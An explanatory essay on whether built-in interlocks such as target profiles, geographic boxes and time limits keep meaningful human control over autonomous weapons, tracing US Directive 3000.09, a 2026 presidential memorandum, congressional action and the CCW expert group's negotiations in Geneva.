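# Can technical interlocks keep meaningful human control over autonomous weapons?

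## What an interlock on a weapon is, and what human control means

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. For decades, warships have carried autonomous guns to shoot down incoming missiles. Manufacturers are now adding the same capability to small attack drones that fly far from the people who launch them. Often nobody will be able to stop or correct such a drone in flight, so any limits a commander wants must be built in before launch. Some engineers and lawyers propose doing this with interlocks, which are hardware or software mechanisms that block an action unless set conditions are met. People disagree about whether an interlock keeps a person's judgment in the use of force or only hides who made the judgment and when.

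Sometimes nobody can step in because contact with the weapon has been lost. Most drones need a continuous link to a human operator. Electronic warfare, terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth can all cut that link, according to *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A drone that can find and strike a target alone does not need the link. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, says the expected military benefit is the ability to operate when communications are poor or absent.

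It is not clear how near such weapons are. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous. The V2U is a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Bondar and Mande write at one point that nobody has fielded full autonomy from end to end, with Russia the closest, and at another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The United States is organising for more of these systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported a plan to have a new command for unmanned forces in initial operation by October 1, 2027.

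The other reason is speed, since a crew may have only seconds for each missile when several approach a ship at once. The Department of Defense directive that sets US policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), makes a special case of supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A person can watch such a weapon and switch it off, but may not have time to consider each shot.

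### Three kinds of interlock

A microwave oven will not run with its door open, because switches at the latch cut the power no matter what the cook presses. The switches use the latch's position as a proxy for the danger, since it usually shows whether the door is keeping the microwaves inside. If the door is shut but bent, the oven may run and leak.

Interlocks on a weapon serve three purposes. An activation lock controls who can start the weapon, for instance by requiring a code that only certain officers have, but it doesn't affect what the weapon does afterwards. A limit on place and time prevents the weapon from firing outside a boundary, after a deadline, or near marked locations. A rule on targets determines what the weapon may strike. A pre-set rule is a targeting condition that people set before launch and the machine then applies.

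Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition after an authorised officer enters the code required to arm it. For two hours, it may strike armoured vehicles inside a 10 km by 10 km box, but not near any protected site on a list that the commander's staff loaded beforehand, such as a hospital and two schools. The box and the list limit where it may strike, the two-hour period limits when, and the rule on armoured vehicles limits its targets.

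Some of these checks are harder to get right than others. The arming lock compares one code with another. The box and the clock compare a position and a time with stored numbers, and work as long as the munition measures both correctly. The target check is harder because somebody has to turn the commander's idea of an "armoured vehicle" into sensor readings, and most of the argument about interlocks concerns that step. The list of protected sites can be incomplete, since a clinic that opened last week in a school gymnasium is on it only if somebody found out and added it.

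Interlocks are also only part of what people usually mean by control. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by a Stockholm peace research institute and the Red Cross, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) sort control measures into three groups. People can restrict the weapon itself (its type of target, task, area, running time and effects), control its surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out, and supervise it and intervene. The researchers conclude that human control needs a combination of all three. Only restrictions on the weapon can be built wholly into it. The commander in the invented case is unlikely to be able to clear civilians from 100 square kilometres of enemy-held ground. If jamming also cuts the link, no one can supervise the weapon, and control depends on the interlocks alone.

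### Autonomous weapons and target profiles

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines an autonomous weapon as one that a person activates and its surroundings then trigger through sensors. Even a simple weapon such as a landmine qualifies, although the US directive leaves mines out of its scope. A drone that only steers itself does not qualify, and neither does a missile that homes in on a target somebody has already picked.

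The difference between selecting a target and describing one is easy to miss. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a particular model of tank does not. "Armoured vehicles in this box" describes a class of target, so the munition in the invented case is autonomous under the US definition as well as the Red Cross's.

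The writer at Just Security reads the directive the same way but describes a case that is hard to classify. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is doubtful that a person selected those targets.

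A weapon that has to find its own target needs a target profile, the set of sensed conditions under which it will apply force. Richard Moyes set out the idea in a 2019 paper for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons. He begins with mines, which are designed with people or vehicles in mind but respond to weight. An anti-personnel mine may go off under anything that presses on it with more than about 10 kg, and an anti-vehicle mine under anything above about 150 kg.

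Every profile has some gap like this between what it matches and what its users want to hit. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines, which a commander intends to use against enemy armour. Civilian vehicles also have hot engines, so the commander has to know that they fit the profile before using the weapon near them. A tighter profile matches fewer unintended objects but misses real targets that give slightly unusual readings. A looser profile matches more enemy targets but also more of everything else, so it needs stricter limits on where the weapon operates. The limits on place and time therefore matter a great deal to the rule on targets, because a crude profile may be tolerable in open sea but reckless in a town.

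Moyes also says that a gunner who fires a shell applies force to a "where and when", because a person has decided that something should explode at that place and moment. A weapon with a target profile instead applies force to a "what", and nobody decides the place or moment. The ICRC concludes that users of autonomous weapons do not choose, and will probably not know, which object will trigger a strike.

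The comparison with the oven does not hold here, because a closed door only permits the oven to run and a cook still has to press start. In the invented case, the conditions hold the munition back until something inside the box matches the profile, away from the listed sites and within the two hours. The munition then strikes without a second person pressing anything. The same rule is both an interlock and a trigger, so people who think of it as a safety device and people who think of it as a machine deciding to kill may be describing the same line of software.

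### Approval, supervision and control before launch

Militaries describe a person's role in a strike in terms of a "loop" of decisions, and the Congressional Research Service explains the three usual versions. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets a person has selected. In the strictest form, a person approves each strike. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, people exercise control only before launch, by deciding to use the weapon and setting its limits.

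If the person does nothing, a weapon that needs approval holds fire, while a supervised weapon goes ahead with the strike. A supervised weapon that loses its link is therefore controlled only by what people decided before launch, unless its designers add an interlock that makes it hold fire when contact fails. The munition in the invented case could have such an interlock, but jamming would then stop it from firing, and the commander would lose the main advantage of having an autonomous weapon. Escalation, in which the machine refers a case its rules do not settle to a named person, has the same problem, because the machine has to reach somebody who can answer in time.

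Which category a weapon falls into often depends more on its operators' orders than on its hardware. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril can carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. In 2023 its chief executive said that the operator still made the final decision once the drone had found a possible target. The same drone can therefore fall into any of the three categories, depending on how its owners choose to use it.

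Militaries currently use autonomous weapons more cautiously than in the invented case. According to the ICRC, they generally use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. The ICRC makes an exception for mines, which armies have used far less carefully. So even if supervised guns on ships have a good record, we can infer little from it about a munition that roams over land with nobody watching.

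### Three rules from the law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, contains three rules that any interlock has to serve. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Commanders also work under rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders on when, where and against whom its forces may use force. These are often narrower than the law and can include a geographic box, a time limit and a list of protected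 sites.

The munition has a different weakness under each of the three rules. An armoured ambulance may match its target profile, which is a problem of distinction. A tank parked against an apartment block also matches, which is a problem of proportionality because the profile describes the tank but not the block. Calling off the attack requires someone to notice that something has changed.

The law binds people, and the ICRC insists that a commander cannot pass the legal assessment to the machine. It treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins when the weapon is activated, so the person who launches the weapon must be satisfied beforehand that every strike it could make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time in the period. In the invented case, that is one decision covering 100 square kilometres and two hours. The ICRC thinks such an assessment is possible only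 under tight constraints, including limits on the type of target. It is harder to say how much of these rules an engineer can write into a machine.

### Meaningful human control and appropriate human judgment

Two phrases dominate the debate about how much a person has to do. Many states and campaigners favour "meaningful human control", the idea that people must keep real control over each use of force. The US standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither phrase has an agreed definition, and Just Security notes that people often use the two interchangeably.

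Control suggests continuing influence over what the weapon does, whereas a person can exercise judgment once, in advance, and then act on it. The US government said in a 2018 paper that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) covers the dispute over whether the military could use the AI company's models in such weapons. It says that, in practice, a person must assess the setting and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own without anyone approving each shot.

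A commander could plausibly meet that standard without ever seeing a vehicle if they understood the munition, had fresh reconnaissance of the box and concluded that armoured vehicles there would be lawful targets for the next two hours. Not all supporters of meaningful human control would object. Boulanin and colleagues found that the competing proposals call for some human control over force in specific attacks but differ on how and when people should exercise it. Article 36, which has long argued for meaningful human control, would permit some weapons that strike a "what", provided that their users understand the profile and control the place and duration of use. It would ban weapons that target people, can change their own profiles or have profiles that nobody can effectively understand. The munition might pass those tests, depending on how its makers built the profile. Neither phrase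 establishes whether one person's judgment can cover 100 square kilometres for two hours.

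## What US Directive 3000.09 asks of the machine and of the commander

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its rules on autonomous weapons, in November 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive permits autonomous weapons under certain conditions and mostly leaves engineers to work out how to meet them. Its main requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...".

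That duty concerns design, and a careless commander could still misuse a weapon that meets it. A separate paragraph therefore requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to act with appropriate care and to obey the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. No mechanism can meet these obligations for them. Other clauses describe things an engineer can build and test, but they also depend on what people know and intend.

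### Finishing within the limits, or stopping

Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) of the 2023 text comes closest to requiring an interlock. It requires the Department of Defense to have "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intend. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator before continuing.

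Suppose the loitering munition from the earlier example starts tracking a vehicle near the edge of its 10 km by 10 km box, and the vehicle then leaves the box. The munition must break off or get input from the operator. If jamming has cut the link, it must break off. An engineer can build this check with a clock, a position sensor and a rule that blocks the dive, and test it on a range.

The 2012 version of the clause mentioned only time, and the 2023 version adds area and other constraints. A weapon that could not finish in time once had to "seek" an operator's input before continuing. Now it has to "obtain" that input, which makes it clearer that an unanswered request is not permission. The new text is weaker in one respect, because the 2012 measures had to "ensure" these results and the 2023 measures only have to give sufficient confidence in them. This is probably more realistic, since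 no test programme can guarantee how a weapon will behave in battle.

The machine can compare its position and the time with stored numbers, but the clause refers to what people intend. If the commander learns after launch that refugees are entering the permitted area, the stored numbers will no longer match the commander's intention. The numbers may also have been wrong from the start. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, by the news outlet NOTUS, says that early in the war in Iran the US mistakenly struck a girls' school that outdated data had reportedly labelled as a military facility. An interlock that relied on the same data would have allowed the strike.

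### Tampering, controls and re-testing

Designers must also include safety features, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity, in proportion to the harm that an unintended strike or an intruder could cause. On the munition, these should stop an enemy from redrawing the box or deleting a hospital from the list of protected sites. The machine can reject any change that does not come from an authorised source, but this check will not prevent an authorised officer from drawing the box badly or leaving a clinic off the list.

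The directive requires the operator's controls to make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, to give feedback on the system's status, and to have clear procedures for turning functions on and off. These requirements suit a weapon that somebody is watching. Once the munition loses its link, however, its operator gets no feedback and cannot switch anything off. The most important screen is then the one on which the commander's staff drew the box before launch. The directive does not require the controls to keep working in flight.

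The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the 2023 text applies to weapons that use AI, are harder for such a munition to meet. They include the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Nobody can do that remotely without a link, so the munition would have to detect the fault itself and shut off automatically. Some faults, such as a failed position sensor, are easy to detect. Mistaking an ambulance for a troop carrier is much harder to detect, because the sensors and software that made the mistake may be the only ones available to check it.

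Section 3 of the directive covers testing. It describes a weapon by its operating states and a matrix of the possible moves between them. The munition might have states for searching, tracking and diving. A geographic interlock would then block the move from tracking to diving whenever the vehicle is outside the box. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.

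When engineers change the software after the first operational trials, testers must check that the change has not degraded critical safety features. They must also identify any new operating states, which may need tests of their own. A change to the matrix of transitions between states may mean testing the whole weapon again. Machine learning, for example, could change a weapon's operating state and so require new tests, according to the Congressional Research Service.

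These rules are in tension with the requirement for fast reprogramming. Before the military fields an autonomous weapon, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. If an enemy starts disguising tanks, there will be pressure for a new target profile within days, but a hurried change could affect the checks that depend on the profile. The directive requires both speed and re-testing but does not say how to balance them.

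The directive also allows some risk. Its definition of failure includes human error, jamming, decoys and false signals as well as broken parts, and designers have to reduce the resulting unintended strikes to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The text specifies that this does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Designers therefore don't have to make the munition hold fire whenever there is doubt. People have to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and the machine applies that decision as a threshold.

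### The missing rule on lost communications

The 2012 directive contained a much more specific rule that amounted to an interlock. If communications with a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform degraded or failed, the weapon could not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone could finish its attack on a tank its pilot had chosen before the link dropped, but it could not select and attack another.

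The 2023 directive omits the 2012 rule that a remotely operated drone must not choose its own targets after losing contact with its operator, for example through jamming. But a drone designed to do this has an autonomous mode, so senior officials must normally review it. The 2012 directive already let senior officials approve exceptions to the rule.

Under the old rule, a tester could check compliance by cutting the link and seeing whether the drone looked for a new target. The current definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what its makers intend it to do, which a tester cannot check the same way. If the weapon accidentally behaves differently, only the general requirements on testing and failure apply. This is a step backwards for anyone who wants limits built into the machine, though a small one if reviewers still ask what happens when the link fails.

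Neither version required fully autonomous weapons to hold fire after losing contact.

### Which weapons go to senior review

Outside a few defensive and non-lethal uses, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

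Before development, the officials verify that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgment, that it makes the weapon finish an engagement within its limits or stop, and that there are plans for testing. Since 2023 they have also had to verify that the weapon's design and planned use together account for risks to anything that is not a target. Before fielding, they look at test results, training and controls. Each stage includes a legal review.

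The officials approve a type of weapon and a way of using it, and do not see the box that a commander draws on a particular day. They could satisfy themselves that the munition stays inside any box it is given, but the commander has to find out whether a particular box contains a crowded market.

The developers need a new approval if the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that they fall outside what the officials approved. For example, an approval to attack tanks in open desert would probably not cover attacking trucks in a town.

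The directive exempts four kinds of use from senior review. Applied to some invented examples, the exemptions work like this:

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Munition that hunts armoured vehicles in a box | Yes | Autonomous, lethal and not defending anything nearby |
| Similar munition that can strike only vehicles an operator has picked | No | Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode |
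| Supervised gun protecting a crewed ship from a salvo of missiles | No | Local defence against equipment |
| Supervised gun protecting an uncrewed boat from drones | No, since 2023 | Defence of a deployed uncrewed vessel |
| Supervised gun that fires on people approaching a base | Yes | Selects people as targets |
| Autonomous jammer used against enemy radar | No | Non-lethal electronic attack on equipment |

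Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements on design, controls and testing. The exemption for uncrewed boats and vehicles is new; the 2012 text covered only the defence of crewed platforms and installations. It is also broader than the exemption for crewed ships, which applies only to time-critical attacks or attacks in overwhelming numbers. This is odd, since the case for acting within seconds is strongest when a crew is at risk.

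The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the makers intend a weapon to work. The Altius drones that Just Security describes, for example, can work alone but reportedly leave the final decision to an operator. The directive requires developers to document why a weapon is exempt and bars commanders from using it outside the exemption without specific approval. An interlock that disabled the autonomous mode would let a tester check that the weapon works only as intended, but the directive does not require one.

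In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review by three senior officials. The 2012 directive did not allow the waiver to cover the legal review, but the 2023 version drops that exception. The practical effect may be small, because a separate clause still requires a legal review whenever the military buys or modifies one of these weapons. The waiver also leaves the basic design and testing requirements in place. A commander might therefore receive a weapon that the senior officials have not reviewed, but its makers should still have tested it.

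It is hard to say how well the review works. In 2022, ten years after the directive appeared, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon had been clear in 2019 about its use of the process but told campaigners in January 2023 that it could not comment on specific weapons. By October 2023, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) described silence on the subject as the department's apparent standard practice.

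### What counts as appropriate judgment

The directive deliberately leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the phrase is vague because the right level of judgment changes with the weapon's surroundings. In its August 2018 paper to the Geneva talks, the United States likewise called "appropriate" a flexible term.

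The 2018 paper also distinguished judgment from control. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike a machine recommends has control over the weapon but exercises little judgment. On this view, the important decisions are the ones the Congressional Research Service lists in its account of the standard (how, when, where and why to use the weapon), and a person can make all of them before launch.

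Reflexive approval is a valid concern, and experiments can test how often it happens, but it can also occur in decisions made before launch. A commander preparing the fiftieth launch of the month might accept the default target profile and last week's box without looking at either. The directive requires training, understandable controls and appropriate care, which should make this less likely. It does not specify how much time or information a commander needs before launch, or how to tell afterwards whether the commander considered the decision.

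Even officials misdescribe the standard. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point. He was "simply wrong", according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Five years later a Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such rule, though the official's statement might describe what the military has done so far. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon covers the case in which no operator intervenes after activation.

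Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the new directive showed the department was serious about having policies and processes in place. But it called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns about autonomous weapons, and judged that it did not radically change the 2012 policy. The directive's failure to define "appropriate" judgment is a large part of the problem. Without a definition, engineers don't know what to build or when it has failed, as they would with a two-hour limit, and reviewers have no minimum to hold the weapon to.

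Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive in 2022, says in its defence that it was written to adapt to new technology. He told NOTUS that he was not very worried about further changes because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. The US government has argued, in another 2018 paper, that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. If that is right, requiring a person to approve every shot could sometimes rule out the safer weapon. Such a rule would also make it hard to defend a ship against a salvo of missiles.

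These are good reasons against requiring a single level of judgment for all weapons, but they do not rule out a minimum. The Pentagon could let the level vary and still require, for example, that a commander understand the target profile and have recent information about the area. Making a weapon reliable does not resolve the criticism either, since a munition can reliably strike everything that matches its profile, including an armoured ambulance. Officials' decisions can also clarify a flexible standard, as happens with many legal standards, but the Pentagon does not release those decisions, so outsiders cannot learn what "appropriate" has meant in practice.

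### The June 2026 memorandum and locks held by vendors

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ordering the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. As of early December, the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, which may contain some of the new policy.

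The memorandum says little about what the update should contain. It does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment". It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also to make sure AI systems are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Nobody could do that for a munition that has lost its link. The Pentagon would have to count automatic checks as corrective action, treat the decision to launch as sufficient, or accept that such a weapon is not controllable in flight.

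Another clause affects interlocks more directly. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that US forces depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions for up to a year.

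The memorandum came out a few months after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which was partly about the use of Anthropic's models in autonomous weapons. In October 2026, a bipartisan group of 17 former US officials asked the federal appeals court in Washington to reconsider its ruling in the dispute, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent reported that month.

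The memorandum is plainly aimed at switches that would let a munition's manufacturer remotely ground every unit if it disapproved of how the military was using them. It is less clear whether the manufacturer could deliver the munition with a rule that only it can remove, such as a ban on striking within 500 metres of a school. If the words about government approval apply to the whole list of forbidden powers, the Pentagon could knowingly accept such a lock. If they apply only to modifying a system, the manufacturer could not keep the lock even with the Pentagon's agreement.

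On either reading, the issue is who controls the lock, and the Pentagon could order the same 500-metre rule for itself while keeping that control. This makes military sense, because a company should not be able to switch off a weapon in the middle of a battle. It also makes democratic sense, since voters do not choose the company's managers. But the policy narrows what interlocks on American weapons can achieve. They can hold a junior operator to a commander's limits, or a commander to those of more senior officers, but they cannot hold the US government to a limit it no longer wants unless Congress or the courts enforce one.

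### The new command and Congress

The Pentagon is changing who buys and runs these weapons. In July 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a new manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to senior leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On September 30, he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). In November, he issued guidance meant to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many such weapons could already skip the senior review if they defend a base or ship under supervision, so the ordinary approval process is the main check on them.

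None of this has openly changed the review in Directive 3000.09, but the new command could complicate it. Under the directive, the armed services, the Special Operations Command and the defence agencies develop weapons and submit them for review, while combatant commanders use them. The Autonomous Warfare Command may both develop weapons and use them. Vincent reports that its planners want acquisition powers and other authorities like those of an armed service, and were due to discuss these with Congress by the end of December 2026. If Congress does not act, the planners say, the defence secretary can delegate whatever authority is available.

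The directive already applies to every combatant command, so its senior review requirement would cover the new one too. The update would have to settle who submits the command's weapons for review and who certifies that its operators have the right training. It would also have to manage a conflict of interest, because a headquarters set up to field drones quickly would presumably help decide which of its own weapons are exempt from that review. The armed services already have that conflict, but rapid fielding is only part of their mission.

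Congress has so far mostly required the Pentagon to report. The Congressional Research Service lists three such laws. The first requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. The second requires an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The third requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. These laws let some members of Congress see decisions that the public cannot, but they do not set a minimum level of human judgment.

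In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would go further and write the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to let humans supervise them and intervene or stop them, with fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near misses.

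The records could matter as much as the controls. If the munition struck an ambulance, investigators could see which readings had matched the profile, then ask whether a sensor failed, an engineer wrote a bad profile or a commander drew a bad box. They could also use the register to check whether the same mistake recurred. The directive already requires technology and data sources that relevant personnel can audit, but the bill is more specific about what the weapon must record.

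The bill's effect on weapons that lose contact is less clear. A strict reading of the duty to allow supervision and manual control would require a munition to stop when its link fails, which would bring back something like the 2012 rule and extend it to autonomous weapons. Under a looser reading, the munition would only need to accept commands when it has a link. The committee probably did not intend the strict reading, since it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

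The draft bill also does not fully settle what judgment means. The Arms Control Association describes the listed features as an attempt to define the standard, while NOTUS reports that the text does not describe what human judgment would look like. Both descriptions are fair, because the bill lists equipment that would help a person exercise judgment but does not specify how much judgment they must exercise. The bill would also give the Pentagon's independent testing office more work just as the department proposes to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The provisions were still not law in late October, when the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill.

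## What states in Geneva have agreed about human control

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. In September 2026 an expert group of the member states agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and on rules and measures that a future agreement could contain. These include a requirement for "control and human judgment". The text is not legally binding, and it does not settle whether a commander who sets a weapon's limits before launch has exercised enough control.

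The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. After three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty or voluntary guidance.

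### How "meaningful" dropped out

Campaigners and many states wanted the text to require "meaningful human control", while the United States wanted "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in its own policy. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the draft after each round of talks. By 2025 he was using a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". His background paper on the phrase is in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. ICT4Peace's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) described "growing convergence" around it.

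"Meaningful" control implies a minimum. A critic can say that an operator who can watch a weapon but has no time to react lacks meaningful control, whatever the setting. "Context-appropriate" control has no obvious minimum because the amount can rise or fall with the circumstances, much as it can under the US standard. Many governments accept either wording. *Human Responsibility Retained* (Lieber Institute, 2026) reports that more than 70 states supported a binding standard based on one phrase or the other in March 2026.

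In March, the United States still refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. At the last session, from August 31 to September 4, the wording became "control and human judgment", in which "human" describes only the judgment. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty had urged states to attach "human" to both nouns. Greece also preferred the old wording but, according to a United Nations transcript, accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Without that clarification, a government could argue that the interlock supplies the control and the commander has to supply only the judgment.

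### The measures in the December 2025 draft

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18, details the measures. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. A weapon still fits this description if an operator has set its target parameters, so building a commander's rules into a weapon does not exempt it.

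The draft says that context-appropriate human judgement and control are needed for the use and effects of these weapons to comply with international law. It lists measures that states "should" take. Some could become technical interlocks, while others depend on people and institutions.

| Measure in the December draft | Could it be an interlock? | What the machine could do |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the types of target | Partly | Block a strike on anything outside the target profile |
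| Limit the duration | Yes | Block strikes after a deadline |
| Limit the area | Yes | Block strikes outside a boundary |
| Limit the number of engagements | Yes | Count strikes and stop at a maximum |
| Restrict use to military objects | Partly | Recognise a tank, but not what a bus is carrying |
| Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters | Yes | Reject changes that no authorised person has made |
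| Allow timely deactivation, or build in self-destruction or self-deactivation | Yes | Obey a stop command or a timer |
| Have a human assess the legal obligations | No | Nothing beyond supplying information |
| Keep a responsible chain of command | No | Check a code, but not whether its holder acts responsibly |
| Train operators and give them instructions | No | Nothing |
| Provide understandable controls | No | Display information, without blocking anything |
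| Test the weapon and review its legality | No | Nothing beyond producing test data |
| Reduce automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily | No | Prompt people to check, at most |
| Hold people accountable and investigate incidents | No | Keep a log for investigators |

The loitering munition from the earlier example could satisfy most of the measures that a machine can enforce. It already has limits on area and time, and it destroys itself in its first strike, so it can engage only once. Its makers could prevent the software from altering the target profile and add a timer that shuts the munition down after the two hours. In a swarm, each munition could stay within its own limits while the swarm as a whole struck far more targets than the commander expected. The limit on engagements would then have to cover the whole swarm, and the munitions might have to communicate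 to enforce it.

Under the deactivation measure, states should ensure that the weapon can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" that it has a mechanism for destroying, deactivating or neutralising itself. The "and/or" weakens the measure, because a munition that nobody can contact could comply by carrying a timer. If the two sides announced a ceasefire 40 minutes after launch and jamming had cut the link, a munition with a two-hour timer would keep searching for targets for another 80 minutes, even though the timer was working correctly.

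The rule on mission parameters is also ambiguous, because it covers only "significant" modifications. It is unclear whether it would cover a munition that learned in flight to accept a slightly different heat signature. An engineer could avoid the problem by blocking all changes in flight, but the draft did not require that.

### What changed by September 2026

In July 2026 the chair circulated a draft of the group's final report. According to Human Rights Watch, the control measures in paragraph 36 still covered the chain of command, limits on operations, human control over changes to targets and missions, and deactivation. The limits on operations included restrictions on the type of target, time, space, scale and number of engagements.

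In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC objected to the removal of the restriction to military objects. It wanted a restriction to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location. A civilian bus, for example, may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon. It may look the same to the sensors on both trips, so a target profile is a poor guide to its status. A tank usually remains a military objective, so a rule written before launch is less likely to be out of date when the weapon strikes.

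The July draft also required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. None of those four words appears in the December text, and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed their return. Pakistan gave the clearest explanation of the four requirements in a session recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Pakistan said that people can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if they can anticipate its behaviour (predictability) and it behaves that way consistently (reliability). After a strike, it said, investigators need traceability and explainability to establish what happened and who was accountable.

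This argument is persuasive for anyone who wants to rely on interlocks. A commander who sets a geographic boundary and loads a target profile has judged only the conditions the machine will apply. If the commander cannot predict what will match the profile, he or she has not judged what the munition will hit.

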